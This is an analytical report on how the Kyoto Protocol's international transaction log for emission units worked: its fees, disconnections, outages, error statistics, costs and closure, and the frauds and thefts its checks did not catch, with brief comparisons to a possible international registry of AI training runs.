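Decision 8/CMP.11, which the treaty's members adopted on 10 December 2015, set the rules on fees for 2016 and 2017. The administrator could disconnect a registry for non-payment only after the first four months of that year, at least two reminders, and consultations with the government. A state that disconnected part-way through a year still owed the full year's fee. If it disconnected in 2016 and stayed disconnected, it owed nothing for 2017.

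Russia's registry disconnected from the international transaction log on 30 December 2015. The UNFCCC lists the disconnection as "in accordance with decision 8/CMP.11" but gives no reason. Russia probably left voluntarily rather than as a penalty for unpaid fees. It left two days before its 2016 fee of EUR 73,394 fell due. At the end of September 2015, all states together owed EUR 58,025 for that year, less than Russia's annual fee of about EUR 75,000. Russia could have owed part of that sum, but the secretariat's later accounts show the fees for 2014 and 2015 as fully paid.

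There was no sign of a technical dispute either. The Russian Federation's *True-up period report* (2015) states that the log found no discrepancies in Russia's transactions during 2014 or between 1 January and 18 November 2015.

By the end of that period, a connection had little commercial value for Russia. After 18 November 2015, states could not transfer or retire units from the first commitment period, and Russia had no target for the second. Russia might still have wanted to carry its surplus forward, but the treaty's members disagreed about whether and how states without a second target could do so, and they had still not agreed in 2025.

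Canada connected its registry to the log on 12 February 2010, but its withdrawal from the Protocol took effect in December 2012, almost three years before the deadline for meeting first-period targets. The enforcement branch therefore never ruled on whether Canada had made its promised 6 per cent cut in emissions. Canada also left EUR 125,527 in log fees unpaid for 2013, about 4 per cent of the total due from all states that year. The secretariat stopped carrying the debt forward because Canada had withdrawn and its registry was no longer connected.

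### Liechtenstein's late retirement of units

States with a second-period target had until 9 September 2023 to retire enough units to cover their emissions. Liechtenstein retired none, although its registry held more than the 1,558,777 units it needed. The enforcement branch's *Final Decision* (UNFCCC, 2025) lists the government's explanations, including gaps in knowledge when staff changed, problems accessing the registry system and an administrative oversight.

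The quick procedure did not apply because the question was about meeting a target, not the right to trade. The enforcement branch received the case in May 2024 and made its final ruling on 4 February 2025. Liechtenstein did not ask for a hearing and sent its first written defence only in January 2025, after the preliminary finding.

The penalties had been written for a treaty with further commitment periods and an active market. The branch ordered that 1.3 tonnes be deducted from Liechtenstein's next assigned amount for every tonne of excess emissions. With no units retired, the deduction would have been about 2.03 million tonnes, but states had not agreed on a third commitment period in which to apply it. The branch also barred Liechtenstein from transferring units to other states, which no state had been able to do since September 2023. The only penalty with a practical effect was an order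 to produce a plan for correcting the failure.

Liechtenstein was willing to retire the units late, but in 2015 the log's administrators had approved a check (code 5259) that rejected retirements after the deadline. According to UNFCCC's *Decision on Resolution of the Question of Implementation with Respect to Liechtenstein* (2025), the enforcement branch invited the log's administrator on 23 June 2025 to make an exception. Liechtenstein completed the retirement on 9 September, exactly two years after the original deadline. UNFCCC records seven transactions totaling 1,616,330 units, 57,553 more than the branch had required. The branch closed the case later that month.

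The check had worked as intended, but it also blocked the only way to fix an administrative mistake. The log could not distinguish a state that had too few units from one that had forgotten to move them between two of its own accounts. People had to work out which had happened and then override the rule.

### What disconnection cost a state

A suspended state lost the right to trade, but its registry could stay connected, so it could still retire units and the log could still reconcile its records. Disconnecting the registry ended both retirement and reconciliation. Neither measure took away the units already in the registry, and except under the EU scheme, firms could still trade with one another within that registry.

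The effect of a suspension therefore depended mainly on whether a state or its firms wanted to trade with other countries. Ukraine was a large seller and regained its rights after five months, the shortest suspension of the six. Croatia, which was suspended longest, connected its registry to the log only two weeks after the branch ruled against it. Active traders may have corrected their faults faster because they had more reason to, but six cases are too few to establish this, and some faults were harder to correct.

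Russia had far more units than Ukraine but much less interest in selling them. At the UN climate talks in Poland in 2008, a Russian official said the country would keep its surplus for use under a later treaty, according to The Moscow Times' *Kyoto Carbon Emission Credits Not for Sale*. The World Bank estimated that this surplus would cover 3.3 billion tonnes by 2012, and at the price of a similar credit it was worth EUR 46 billion. Russia added about 1.6 billion units in 2009 and had still sold none of its surplus, according to *Russia emissions fall after 10 years*, a news item from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. A ban on selling has little effect on a government that does not intend to sell. Reports of training runs are not traded, so an AI agreement would need some other benefit to withhold.

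Disconnection also deprived other states of information. A state without a second-period target had to submit tables for that period only for years in which its registry was connected to the log at some point. Russia still had to submit them for 2014 and 2015, and Bothe Palisoc (2017), in *Standard Independent Assessment Report*, found both sets missing. The Russian registry's public website also lacked the names and types of accounts and information on joint implementation projects. Russia no longer had to submit the tables once a full calendar year had passed without a connection.

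States sometimes complied without the threat of a trading ban. Liechtenstein corrected its failure when a ban could no longer hurt it, and spent months training staff and writing new procedures. But it already held the units it needed, so it did not have to buy any or cut emissions further. Canada faced a much harder target and could avoid a ruling by leaving the treaty.

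## Delays, outages, error rates and cost

The log could check a registry's transactions only after that registry had connected to it, and most registries connected late. The first commitment period began on 1 January 2008, but 25 EU registries connected together on 16 October, nine and a half months later. Norway and Liechtenstein followed on 21 October and Ukraine a week after that.

The log's administrator issued an assessment report for each registry once it had passed technical tests. By the UNFCCC's listed dates, 21 of the 25 EU registries had their reports by the end of 2007. The Union's own registry followed in February 2008, Bulgaria and Romania in April, and Denmark on the day of the switch. Most were technically ready more than ten months before they went live, and Hungary connected on its own in July. The delay probably had more to do with moving an active market all at once than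 with any one country's software.

In the meantime, European firms could still trade allowances with one another through the EU's own log. But credits from projects in developing countries could reach accounts in national registries only through the international log, so firms in the 25 registries could not receive them for most of 2008. They also could not exchange units with Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland, which were already connected.

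A few states took much longer. Iceland received its assessment report in January 2008 but did not connect until May 2010. Monaco received its report in April 2008 and connected on 30 July 2015, less than four months before the deadline for using first-period units. Belarus and Kazakhstan were still not connected in September 2025.

### Volumes

Traffic grew quickly once the EU registries had joined. UNFCCC lists 225,119 completed transactions for the year to October 2009 and 400,337 for the year after. These totals include every transfer between two countries twice, once for the seller's registry and once for the buyer's. Without the double entries, the log completed about 182,500 transactions in the first year and 318,500 in the second, or roughly 26,500 a month in the second year.

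Almost three-quarters of the second year's transactions were sales between accounts in the same registry, and these sales reached the log only because of the EU scheme. France's registry alone accounted for nearly half of them. Under the treaty alone, without this regional market, the log would have handled far fewer transactions at its busiest.

### Availability

While the log was offline, no registry could complete a transaction that needed the log's approval. The administrator reported availability above 99.5 per cent in each of the three years to 2011, but counted only unplanned outages as downtime.

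| Twelve months | Reported availability | Planned outages | Unplanned outages | Availability with both included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 to September 2009 | 99.63% | 63 hours | 32 hours | 98.9% |
| September 2009 to August 2010 | 99.64% | 243 hours | 30 hours | 96.9% |
| October 2010 to September 2011 | 99.55% | not given | about 39 hours | not known |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 100% | about 59 hours | none | 99.33% |

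For the last two periods UNFCCC gives percentages and no hours, so the hours in those rows follow from the percentages.

In the year to August 2010, planned work kept the log offline for the equivalent of ten full days, nearly four times as long as in the year before, but the reported figure hardly changed. Sellers could not complete deliveries during either maintenance or faults, although the administrator announced maintenance in advance, so firms could plan around it. Maintenance would have disrupted little trading if it took place while the log's service desk was closed, from midnight on Friday until 8 p.m. on Sunday, but the annual report gives only the total length of the outages, not when they occurred.

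The log's mass storage devices failed several times in 2011, according to UNFCCC. The administrator replaced only the storage, after finding that replacing all the servers or renting virtual ones on shared infrastructure would raise running and licensing costs. The log moved to cloud hosting in February 2019, and UNFCCC describes its availability as stable since then. In an April 2025 test, a secondary site took over within 50 minutes, against a target of three hours.

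The annual reports describe few individual incidents. In the clearest case, from February 2009, a configuration fault caused a national registry to lose 761 messages, and many transactions timed out as a result. The log's availability figure could not reflect this, because the fault was in the registry. The administrator counted hours, messages and support requests, which do not show what an outage cost a firm waiting for its units.

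Transactions also became faster. UNFCCC reports that completion times fell significantly after November 2010, and attributes this to improvements in the log and in the data exchange standards. In the year to September 2025, the average was 1.1 seconds, including the time messages spent in the registries. However, nearly all of that year's transactions involved only one registry, and these needed fewer messages than a sale between two countries.

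### Why transactions failed

The administrator tracked two kinds of failure. A transaction was *terminated* if the proposal failed a check or the buyer's registry refused it. The annual reports call a transaction "cancelled" if it timed out after 24 hours without a result, which is unrelated to the cancellation of units.

The share of transaction proposals that timed out fell from 0.33 per cent in the year to October 2010 to 0.03 per cent the following year. Terminations settled at around 1 per cent from March 2011. The figures for January and February 2011 are unusable because the EU had halted trading after a series of thefts.

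UNFCCC published a breakdown of the causes of terminations in 2010:

| Cause | Share of terminations |
|---|---|
| Limits in the design of the message flow | 60% |
| The registry proposed a transaction while the log did not have it set as fully operational | 18% |
| The proposal included units on which the registry's records and the log's disagreed | 10% |
| Faults in national registry software | 8% |
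| Other causes, including refusals by the buyer's registry | 4% |

The largest cause was therefore the common specification. In June 2009 the administrator proposed fixing this with the new order of messages, in which the log's record changed first. The new order was in use by October 2010.

The next two causes were coordination failures. For example, a registry might come back from maintenance and start sending proposals before its administrator had arranged with the service desk to reopen the connection. Or a firm might try to sell units while administrators were still working out why the two databases had different records of them.

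None of the named causes was an attempt to break the treaty's rules. Attempts by a state to issue too many units, or to sell units it had to hold in reserve, could be counted only in the "other" 4 per cent or perhaps in the 8 per cent that UNFCCC attributed to faulty software. If the 2010 shares still applied when 1 per cent of proposals were terminated, the "other" group would have been about one proposal in 2,500.

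This is only weak evidence that the checks were unnecessary. A national registry could run many of the same checks before it sent a proposal, and a government had little reason to try to issue too many units if it knew the log would reject the proposal. The statistics cover only proposals that reached the log, so they cannot distinguish states that the checks deterred from states that never meant to cheat. But they show that the log's routine rejections were overwhelmingly due to problems with timing, data and software. States that built national AI registries to a shared specification should expect similar rejections in the early years.

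The checks also let through valid proposals made by mistake. Several firms cancelled units they had meant to keep. In 2009 the registries' administrators agreed on a procedure for reversing such cancellations. In 2010 they agreed on another for reversing mistaken retirements, which they had used once by that October.

### Faults in the national registries

The administrator kept a list of faults in the states' registry software. By October 2009, developers' tests had found 354 issues, of which 320 had been fixed. Two years later the total was 467, but new issues had fallen to about four a month. A separate list covered faults in registries already in operation. In the year to October 2009 it grew to 30 problems, 23 of which involved a major loss of function, and administrators had resolved only seven. In 29 of the 30 cases, the registry did not follow the data exchange standards.

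UNFCCC found that six unnamed registries caused 90 per cent of terminated transactions and 82 per cent of the reconciliations that found a difference. The administrator argued that service desk costs would fall greatly if those six reviewed their systems. It repeated both percentages in 2010 and 2011.

The concentration is less striking when compared with transaction volume. The six busiest registries in the year to October 2009 (France, Denmark, the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands) had 83 per cent of the listed transactions. The worst of the six unnamed registries caused 42 per cent of terminations, and France's registry had 42 per cent of the transactions. If the six unnamed registries were largely the same as the six busiest, their error rates were close to average, and they produced most of the errors because they handled most of the trading.

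Administrators had to sort out many of these failures by hand. Requests to the service desk about the live system fell by a third, from 2,032 in the year to October 2009 to 1,350 the year after, even though transactions rose by about three-quarters. UNFCCC attributes the fall to the new message order and the additional status settings for registries. In the year to September 2025 the desk handled 332 requests, none urgent.

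### The splitting of unit blocks

Registries recorded units as blocks of consecutive serial numbers, so a single line could stand for a million units. This created a problem that nobody had solved at the design stage, and it grew worse as the market became more active.

If a firm holds a block of units numbered 1 to 100,000 and sells 30,000 of them, its registry splits the block into 1 to 30,000 for the buyer and 30,001 to 100,000 for the seller. If the buyer then sells 5,000 units to each of six other firms, the original block is in seven pieces. Registries could in principle rejoin pieces with adjacent numbers, but only if the pieces came back to the same account, and in an active market they usually ended up with different owners.

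After several years of trading, a bank that had bought 100,000 units from many sellers might hold them in hundreds of small blocks. A proposal to sell them all had to list every block, and the log had to check each one. Some proposals became so long that the systems failed to process them. Reconciliation had the same problem, because the lists of serial numbers also grew longer.

Large transactions were the most exposed to this, and they accounted for most of the market. In the year to October 2009, the largest tenth of transactions moved 2.2 billion units, three and a half times as many as the next tenth.

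The administrators considered several remedies. The board that approved changes to the standards rejected an August 2009 proposal to "defragment" the registries. In June 2010, fifteen registry administrators and the operators of both logs tested how many blocks their systems could handle in one transaction. The tests led to the limit of 3,000 blocks, so a seller with more had to split the sale into several transactions. The administrators also changed the reconciliation process for the most active registries and improved the log's own performance. The working group on the problem disbanded in May 2011, after a final test of large reconciliations with Japan.

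A register of training runs would not have this trouble, since nobody would divide a report and resell the parts.

### Fees and spending

States paid for the log through annual fees. The budgeted total was USD 2.5 million for 2007, USD 4.5 million for 2008 and USD 4.7 million for 2009. Most of the spending was in euros, so from 2010 the budget was too, which removed the exchange-rate risk. Fees then fell in steps:

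| Year | Fees due from all states |
|---|---|
| 2010 | EUR 3,014,423 |
| 2012 | EUR 2,885,010 |
| 2014 | EUR 2,740,760 |
| 2016 | EUR 2,602,275 |
| 2018 | EUR 1,352,360 |
| 2020 | EUR 1,055,388 |
| 2022 | EUR 675,974 |
| 2024 | none |

States paid a total of USD 11.2 million for the international transaction log from 2007 to 2009, and EUR 28.5 million from 2010 to 2023. These sums exclude the cost of the national registries. In their 2025 decision on the log, the treaty's members described the cost of maintaining a national registry as significant but gave no figure.

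Each state paid according to a fixed scale, regardless of how much it used the log. In 2010 Japan paid EUR 428,028, and its registry took part in 934 transactions in the year to October. Denmark paid EUR 37,882, and its registry took part in 55,123.

Many states paid their fees late. In both 2010 and 2011, more than EUR 1 million, or 35 per cent of the year's fees, was still unpaid on 1 April. The administrator set up a reserve equal to about one month's spending to cover such gaps. Russia had paid nothing for 2008 or 2009, and the administrator suspended its registry in 2009. The registry resumed operation on 21 October 2010, after Russia paid what it owed.

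In 2010–2011 the administrator had seven posts, five professional and two support. It expected to spend EUR 5.5 million over the two years, 58 per cent on contractors and consultants and 26 per cent on its own staff. Contractors ran the servers and the service desk and maintained the software.

The budget for 2024–2025 was EUR 3.3 million, which the administrator took entirely from money left over from earlier periods. UNFCCC's *Budget performance for the biennium 2024–2025 as at 31 December 2025* (2026) reports actual spending of EUR 2,594,701 and gives a slightly lower budget of EUR 3.1 million.

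Annual spending on the international transaction log fell by about half between 2010 and 2025, while the number of transactions fell by more than 98 per cent. The cost per transaction therefore rose from roughly EUR 9 to EUR 250. Hosting, security, backup sites and a staffed service desk cost money even when there is little traffic. An international register of large training runs would also have few entries, so its cost would depend mainly on how secure and continuously available states wanted it to be.

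### Closure

In its last full reporting year, to September 2025, the log handled 5,105 transactions, almost all of them cancellations. It terminated none of them, none timed out, and reconciliations found no differences. Three-quarters of the transactions took place in the clean development mechanism registry, and no units moved between national registries. Because the work was so simple, the lack of failures is little evidence of how the system would have coped with another 26,500 transactions a month.

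The international transaction log had no agreed budget beyond December 2025, and UNFCCC warned that October that operations would have to stop by the end of the year. On 22 November, the treaty's members, meeting in Belém, Brazil, decided to keep it running for three more months. In their decision, they noted the log's falling traffic and the cost of national registries. They also noted that states with targets for the second commitment period had met them and that the deadline for trading had passed. According to UNFCCC, the members allowed EUR 615,000 from unspent balances for the log's final months of operation and for closing it down.

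The decision required the secretariat to cut off access to every registry on the closing date, 31 March 2026. The British government gives 1 April as the closing date for its own registry, which suggests that the shutdown went ahead on schedule. The clean development mechanism registry was to keep operating separately, with credit cancellations allowed until the end of 2026.

The administrator's role was to continue until 30 September 2026 so that the secretariat could dismantle the system and archive its records. The members noted the "historical importance" of these records. They required the secretariat to keep the data from the clean development mechanism registry for at least 15 years after that registry closes. They also asked for long-term archiving of the log's records but set no minimum period.

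## Fraud and theft, and why the central checks missed them

The log's error statistics leave out the largest losses in the system's history. Between 2008 and 2011, criminals used emission units to defraud European governments of about EUR 5 billion in tax, and thieves stole units worth tens of millions of euros from firms' accounts. The log recorded these transfers as successful because they broke none of the rules it checked.

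Two other problems involved no theft. Hungary resold credits that its firms had already used under EU rules, and many project credits probably represented emission cuts that would have happened without the projects.

| Case | Kind of failure | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tax fraud, 2008–2009 | Lawful transfers used for a crime | About EUR 5 billion in lost tax |
| Phishing of registry users, early 2010 | Stolen credentials | About 250,000 allowances in Germany |
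| Thefts from registry accounts, November 2010 to January 2011 | Stolen credentials | 1.6 million allowances from one firm in Romania, 475,000 from one in the Czech Republic |
| Hungary's resale of used credits, 2010 | Gap between two rulebooks | Nearly 2 million credits |
| Doubtful project credits | False or weak inputs | Perhaps 600 million tonnes of extra emissions |

The tax fraud and the thefts mainly involved EU allowances, whose transfers both logs had to approve from October 2008.

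### Tax fraud with valid transfers

The most costly fraud exploited value-added tax (VAT) and did not require breaking into an account. VAT is a sales tax that the seller adds to the price and passes on to the state. Business customers can claim the tax back. EU rules exempted cross-border sales of allowances from VAT but not sales within a country, as Sartor explains in *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS* (2011).

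Suppose a trader in France bought 100,000 allowances from a German firm at EUR 15 each, and paid EUR 1.5 million without VAT. The trader then sold them to a French company for EUR 1.5 million plus 20 per cent VAT, received EUR 1.8 million, and disappeared without passing the EUR 300,000 in VAT to the French state. The French company, which might be honest, claimed its EUR 300,000 back, so the state paid out money it had never received. If someone then sold the allowances abroad, the same allowances could be used to repeat the fraud, which is why investigators call it carousel fraud.

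Europol's *Carbon Credit fraud causes more than 5 billion euros damage* (2009) estimates the loss at about EUR 5 billion over 18 months. In some countries, fraud accounted for up to 90 per cent of market volume. Carbon Pulse, a news service, gave a figure of more than EUR 5 billion when covering a 2015 report by the European Court of Auditors. At EUR 3 of tax per allowance, as in the example, a loss of EUR 5 billion would require taxed sales of about 1.7 billion allowances, many of them the same units sold repeatedly. Transparency International's *Carbon Tax Fraud in France* reports that one French gang made close to EUR 400 million.

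The fraud grew just after the EU registries connected to the international log. Market platforms noticed an unusual rise in trading in late 2008, and volume peaked in May 2009. In each transfer, the seller held the units, the buyer's state was eligible to trade, and both registries recorded the sale correctly. The crime came later, when the trader failed to pay the tax. The log received no prices or invoices and had no connection to the tax authorities.

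The log could have shown the surge in traffic, but none of its checks measured how often an account traded. Its transaction totals for 2009 therefore include a large but unknown amount of fraudulent trading and overstate how much the legitimate market needed the system.

By early June 2009, people across the market knew about the frauds, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How major banks turned a blind eye to the theft of billions* (2019). The scheme had begun in France and moved to the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and it later reached Germany and Italy. By December 2009, France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Spain had changed their tax rules, according to EUbusiness' *Tax fraud loses EU carbon trading billions*, but fraudsters could still move to a country that had not changed its rules.

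Denmark was one of the countries where Europol saw trading peak. The Danish Energy Agency's *Collaboration among authorities makes carbon trading fraud more difficult* denies that fraudsters used the Danish registry extensively and says the agency followed EU rules on opening accounts. Those rules gave weak protection, because a fraudster could hold a properly opened account and make valid transfers from it.

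To stop the fraud, the European Commission, the EU's executive, amended the VAT rules in April 2010 to make the buyer responsible for the tax on allowances. Sellers then no longer collected the tax, so they could not steal it. Sartor found that some member states had still not applied the change consistently by February 2011.

Prosecutions took much longer. In Germany, prosecutors brought cases against seven Deutsche Bank employees, and in 2016 a court jailed a former regional sales manager for three years.

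### Phishing of registry users

On 28 January 2010, thieves sent fake emails to registry users in several European countries and elsewhere, asking them to enter their account details on a website. Seven of the nearly 2,000 users of Germany's registry did so, according to the Federal Environment Agency's *Phishing attack on emissions trading accounts* (2010). The thieves used the details to take about 250,000 allowances, worth about EUR 12 each, from the victims' accounts. The magazine D+C reported that they moved the allowances to an account in Denmark and sold them.

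In the log, the theft looked like an ordinary transfer from Germany to Denmark. The proposal came from the German registry with a valid certificate, and the accounts held the units. The log had no data on who owned the accounts, and even a list of owners would not have helped, because the thieves had logged in as the owners. Reconciliation could not reveal the theft either, because both registries and the log correctly showed that the units had moved to Denmark.

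People noticed the attack within hours. The German authority warned its users the same day, froze transfers out of its registry the next day, and planned to reopen on 4 February. The Netherlands and Norway alerted the European Commission, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD 2010). The Commission said the attack had not compromised the EU's registry or its log.

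The international log was also secure, according to its first annual security test, which the UNFCCC commissioned in March and April 2010. The testers examined the log's web services, firewall, database and administrative procedures. The thieves had not needed to attack any of these, because a password from a factory's office was enough to start a transfer that the log would approve.

After the first phishing emails, the log's administrator cut the affected registries' network connections and wrote an emergency procedure. It used the procedure in March, when a second wave began, and all the national registries were eventually operating normally again.

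Cutting the connection isolated the registry, and in EU countries it also stopped sales within the registry. The disruption affected everyone with an account there, including the firms that had ignored the emails.

### The thefts of November 2010 to January 2011

The next attacks were more sophisticated. In November 2010 the German registry closed for several days after a failed attack with a Trojan, a harmful program that hides on a user's computer. A similar attack in Romania succeeded on 16 November, when thieves took 1.6 million allowances from the accounts of the cement company Holcim.

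According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Holcim (Romania) v Commission* (2016), one million of the stolen allowances went first to Italy and 600,000 to Liechtenstein. Global Cement, a trade publication, reverses the two amounts. It also traces some of the allowances onwards to accounts in the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France, and then to exchanges in Paris and Amsterdam. When Holcim sued in July 2012, it valued the unrecovered allowances at about EUR 15 million.

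Holcim notified the Commission on 24 November, eight days after the theft, and asked it to have the national registries freeze the allowances. The Commission ran the EU's log and could use it to find any allowance by its serial number. It replied in December that recovering stolen allowances was a matter for national law and that it had no power to block them.

Holcim lost in court twice. EU law required the Commission to run an automated check on each transaction and to notify member states of any irregularity, which then had to hold up the transaction. But the check looked for faults in the transaction itself. The lower court had held that Holcim needed to prove that the check could have detected the theft, and the Court of Justice left that ruling in place. After a security breach that threatened the system, a separate provision let the Commission suspend access to the whole system, or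 a national administrator suspend access to a registry. Neither provision allowed the Commission to stop one block of stolen units.

Confidentiality made stolen allowances harder to recover. The Commission treated transaction data as secret for five years and refused to tell Holcim where its allowances were. Romanian prosecutors asked for the data in January 2011, and the EU's anti-fraud office sent them a hard drive with 300 gigabytes of data in April. By then the allowances had passed through several owners. International Power and ScottishPower were among the companies that surrendered some of them to cover their own emissions, according to *Holcim mulls next move after EU court rejects carbon theft lawsuit*. The companies argued that they had bought the allowances in good faith.

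The attacks continued on 10 January 2011, when hackers struck the Austrian registry. On 18 January, thieves took 475,000 allowances, worth about EUR 7 million, from Blackstone Global Ventures, a trading firm in the Czech city of Brno. *Carbon credits 'stolen'* (2011) traces the allowances through Poland and Estonia to Liechtenstein, where the trail ended. The Czech power company CEZ (2011) also found two unauthorised transactions.

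The Czech registry did not yet require two-factor login, which needs a second proof of identity besides a password. According to *Carbon allowance thieves force* (2011), it had planned to introduce new security on 19 January, the day after the theft.

The victim discovered the loss before any central system did. Forest Trends' *Carbon Crooks Arrested in Romania?* reports that the trader checked the firm's account at about eight in the morning and found it empty, with the account details changed. The registry's staff then had to search their records by hand for the serial numbers. The log normally completed a transfer within minutes and treated it as final. Stolen units could therefore cross several borders overnight, and each transfer passed the checks because the latest holder did hold the units.

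Estimates of the total loss that month differ. Sartor reported that people in the market believed several million allowances had gone missing. The Wall Street Journal's *EU says 38 million lost in carbon* (2011) gives a lower total of 38 million, presumably in dollars, which is about EUR 28 million at the article's exchange rate, or roughly 1.9 million allowances. That is too small to include both all of Holcim's loss and the Czech one.

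Sources also disagree about which registries the hackers attacked. Agence Europe's *CO2 market suspended following online attacks* (2011) lists Austria, the Czech Republic, Greece, Poland and Estonia. Sartor lists Romania and Italy instead of Poland and Estonia. Stolen Czech allowances had passed through Poland and Estonia, so early reports may have confused the registries that thieves broke into with those that received the stolen units.

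### The halt to registry transfers

At 7 p.m. on 19 January 2011, the Commission suspended transfers in every EU registry. States could still allocate allowances to firms, and firms could still surrender them to cover their emissions. Five weeks earlier, the Commission had told Holcim that halting transfers until registries had bank-level security would be disproportionate and had no legal basis. *Announcement of transitional measure* (2011), a notice republished by the Romanian power exchange OPCOM, attributes the change to recurring security breaches over the previous two months.

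On 24 January, the member states agreed on minimum security requirements, and each registry had to show the Commission that it met them before reopening. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and the United Kingdom resumed on 4 February, according to OPCOM's *Update on transitional measure* (2011). The European Commission's *Update on transitional measure* (2011) states that Spain's registry was only the seventh to reopen, on 16 February. UNFCCC dates the start of the reopening to 25 January, which conflicts with the Commission's notices. The reopening ended in March.

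The halt closed well-protected registries along with weak ones. Germany's had resisted an attack two months before, but its users still waited more than two weeks for it to reopen. The damage to the market was limited because about 80 per cent of daily trading was in futures, contracts for later delivery, and these continued to trade, though more slowly. *Hacking attack prompts doubts* (2011) reports that futures trading on the main London exchange ran at about 475,000 tonnes an hour on the morning after the suspension, down from 1.2 million the day before.

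The Commission had tried a more targeted remedy after the first phishing attack, when it proposed common security rules for all registries. Member states approved the rules in April 2010. From October, the rules required identity checks on anyone opening an account and let administrators suspend suspicious accounts. Sartor reports that only half of the 27 member states' registries had adopted the rules by 24 January 2011, and that the successfully attacked registries were understood to be among those that had not.

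This suggests that the rules worked, but the comparison is rough. An identity check at account opening would make it harder to open the accounts that received the stolen units, but it would not stop a thief from logging in as an existing customer. Registries that adopted the rules promptly may also have had better security in general.

A Commission spokeswoman said that each member state was responsible for the security of its own registry. But a thief who entered through the Czech registry could sell to buyers in any country, so every state bore some of the risk from the weakest registry. The Commission could close a registry but had little other power to make a state improve it.

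Sartor describes several further proposals, including a delay of several hours before a transfer became final and a published list of stolen serial numbers. Units could not leave the registries, so in principle anyone with the data could have traced them. The Commission thought it had no mandate to publish such a list, and buyers worried about unknowingly buying stolen units.

### What the log's administrator could change

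The UN administrator's powers over security were narrower than the Commission's. In the winter of 2010–2011 the administrator again disconnected the affected registries, and each had to file an incident report before reconnecting. It also set up a security working group with the national administrators. The group recommended ways for registries to verify their users and proposed that the annual assessment cover this.

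In the 2011 assessment, some states did not accurately report the changes they had made to support user authentication, and the assessors encouraged them to report more fully the next year. The log's automatic checks still did not test how a firm's employee had logged in, so the administrator depended on governments to describe their own controls.

The UNFCCC's *Options for, and road map to, information security implementation* (2014) shows how much of registry security remained voluntary. The data exchange standards required security controls only on the connection between a registry and the log, and each registry decided whether to do more. The working group listed 95 controls, of which the standards already required 27. It classed another 50 as part of an international norm for managing information security and recommended the other 18.

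Seventeen registries answered a survey about these controls, 13 of them from the EU system, which had consolidated by then. They reported having all the mandatory controls and some of the others. Since the survey was voluntary and the registries assessed themselves, the true situation was probably worse. The administrator concluded that nothing guaranteed consistent security across the system, and advised against leaving things as they were.

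The treaty's members ended their review of the subject in June 2015 (UNFCCC, *Matters relating to the administrator of the international transaction log*, 2015). They asked for an updated procedure on security incidents and for another review, in 2016, of registries with incomplete plans for keeping services running. This was more than five years after the first phishing emails and five months before the deadline for trading first-period units.

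### Hungary's resale of used credits

In Hungary's case, the two rulebooks gave different answers about the same credit.

Under the EU scheme, a factory had to surrender one allowance to the government for each tonne it emitted. For part of the total, it could instead surrender certified emission reductions, which were credits from projects in developing countries. Once a factory had surrendered a credit, EU rules did not allow another firm to use it to meet its own obligation.

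Hungary's obligation under the Kyoto Protocol was separate. The state had to retire one unit for each tonne the whole country emitted, but it could choose the type of unit. If its factories surrendered ten credits, the government could retire ten assigned amount units from its original allowance instead. The ten credits then stayed in a government account and still counted as unused under the treaty.

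Hungary had a large surplus of assigned amount units. Project credits sold for slightly more and came with fewer restrictions on how a government could spend the money, according to Climate Action Network's *Banking of AAU Surpluses Considered Harmful* (2010). The government therefore retired assigned amount units and sold nearly 2 million surrendered credits. UNFCCC figures for the end of 2010 are consistent with this account, showing 49.6 million assigned amount units and no project credits in Hungary's retirement account.

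A Hungarian broker, Hungarian Energy Power, bought the credits and sold them on the basis that nobody could use them again for EU compliance. Microdyne, a London trader, passed them to a client in Hong Kong and later said it had told the client their history. *CO2 Market Rift Over Hungary May Shrink Trading, Investors Say* (2010) reports both companies' accounts. In March 2010, about 7,000 of the credits were on sale on BlueNext, a Paris exchange, as if they were still usable in Europe.

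The international log correctly approved the transfers under its own rules. The serial numbers were genuine, the units were in a holding account, and nobody had retired or cancelled them. The EU's system didn't stop them from coming back either, which Sartor attributes to a legal loophole that let used credits back into European firms' accounts. The restriction was in contracts and letters between traders, and nothing in the credit's own record prevented its return.

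If a second European factory had surrendered one of these credits, the same one-tonne credit would have covered two tonnes of emissions. The Kyoto accounts would still have balanced, because Hungary had retired another unit in its place. Climate Action Network warned that large-scale resales of this kind could undermine the EU's carbon price. Losses seem to have been small, although buyers on BlueNext held credits that were worth less than they had thought.

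BlueNext noticed the problem and suspended trading in these credits on 17 March. The next day, the Commission announced that it would block used credits from re-entering the scheme, starting in August, as Chestney (2010) reported for Reuters. *The recycled CER cabaret* (2010), by the Hungarian research centre REKK, notes that the government had stipulated that the credits must not return to the EU market. Instead of relying on such promises, the new rules required surrendered credits to go into a retirement account in the registry, from which nobody could resell them.

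### Accurate records of doubtful credits

A credit could also pass every check under both rulebooks even if the emission cut it represented never happened. The log could check how many credits a project received, but not whether the project had cut emissions.

Some of the largest projects destroyed industrial waste gases. Factories that make certain refrigerants also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and could earn credits by destroying it. Critics feared that the credits were valuable enough for factories to produce more HFC-23 just to be paid for destroying it. According to Sandbag's *International Offsets and the EU 2009* (2016), HFC and nitrous oxide projects supplied 84.3 per cent of the certified emission reductions that European firms surrendered in 2009, and ten projects supplied 66 per cent.

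Sandbag, which campaigned for stricter climate policy, wanted the EU to phase these credits out. Its figures show how heavily the market relied on a few factories, but not how many of the credits were false, since the factories would have produced much of the gas anyway and destroying it was a real benefit.

In 2015 the Stockholm Environment Institute studied the other kind of project credit, which came from joint implementation in industrialised countries. It assessed whether each of 60 randomly sampled projects would plausibly have gone ahead without income from credits, and concluded that about three-quarters of the credits were unlikely to represent additional emissions cuts. Using them might have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

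The host state converted these credits from its own allowance, so a false credit took a unit from the host without reducing its emissions. This protected against false credits only if the host needed the unit, and a host with a surplus did not. Suppose a state had 500 million units and expected to emit only 300 million tonnes. It could convert 50 million units into credits for worthless projects, sell them abroad and still have 150 million to spare. The buyers could then emit 50 million tonnes more, and the host would not have to cut anything to make up for it.

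The log had no independent figure to check for track 1 projects. Even with an approved figure, it could only have compared two numbers. It could not have established whether a project was additional, because that depends on what the owner would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe directly. For the same reason, the Institute's total is an informed estimate.

### What the log did prevent

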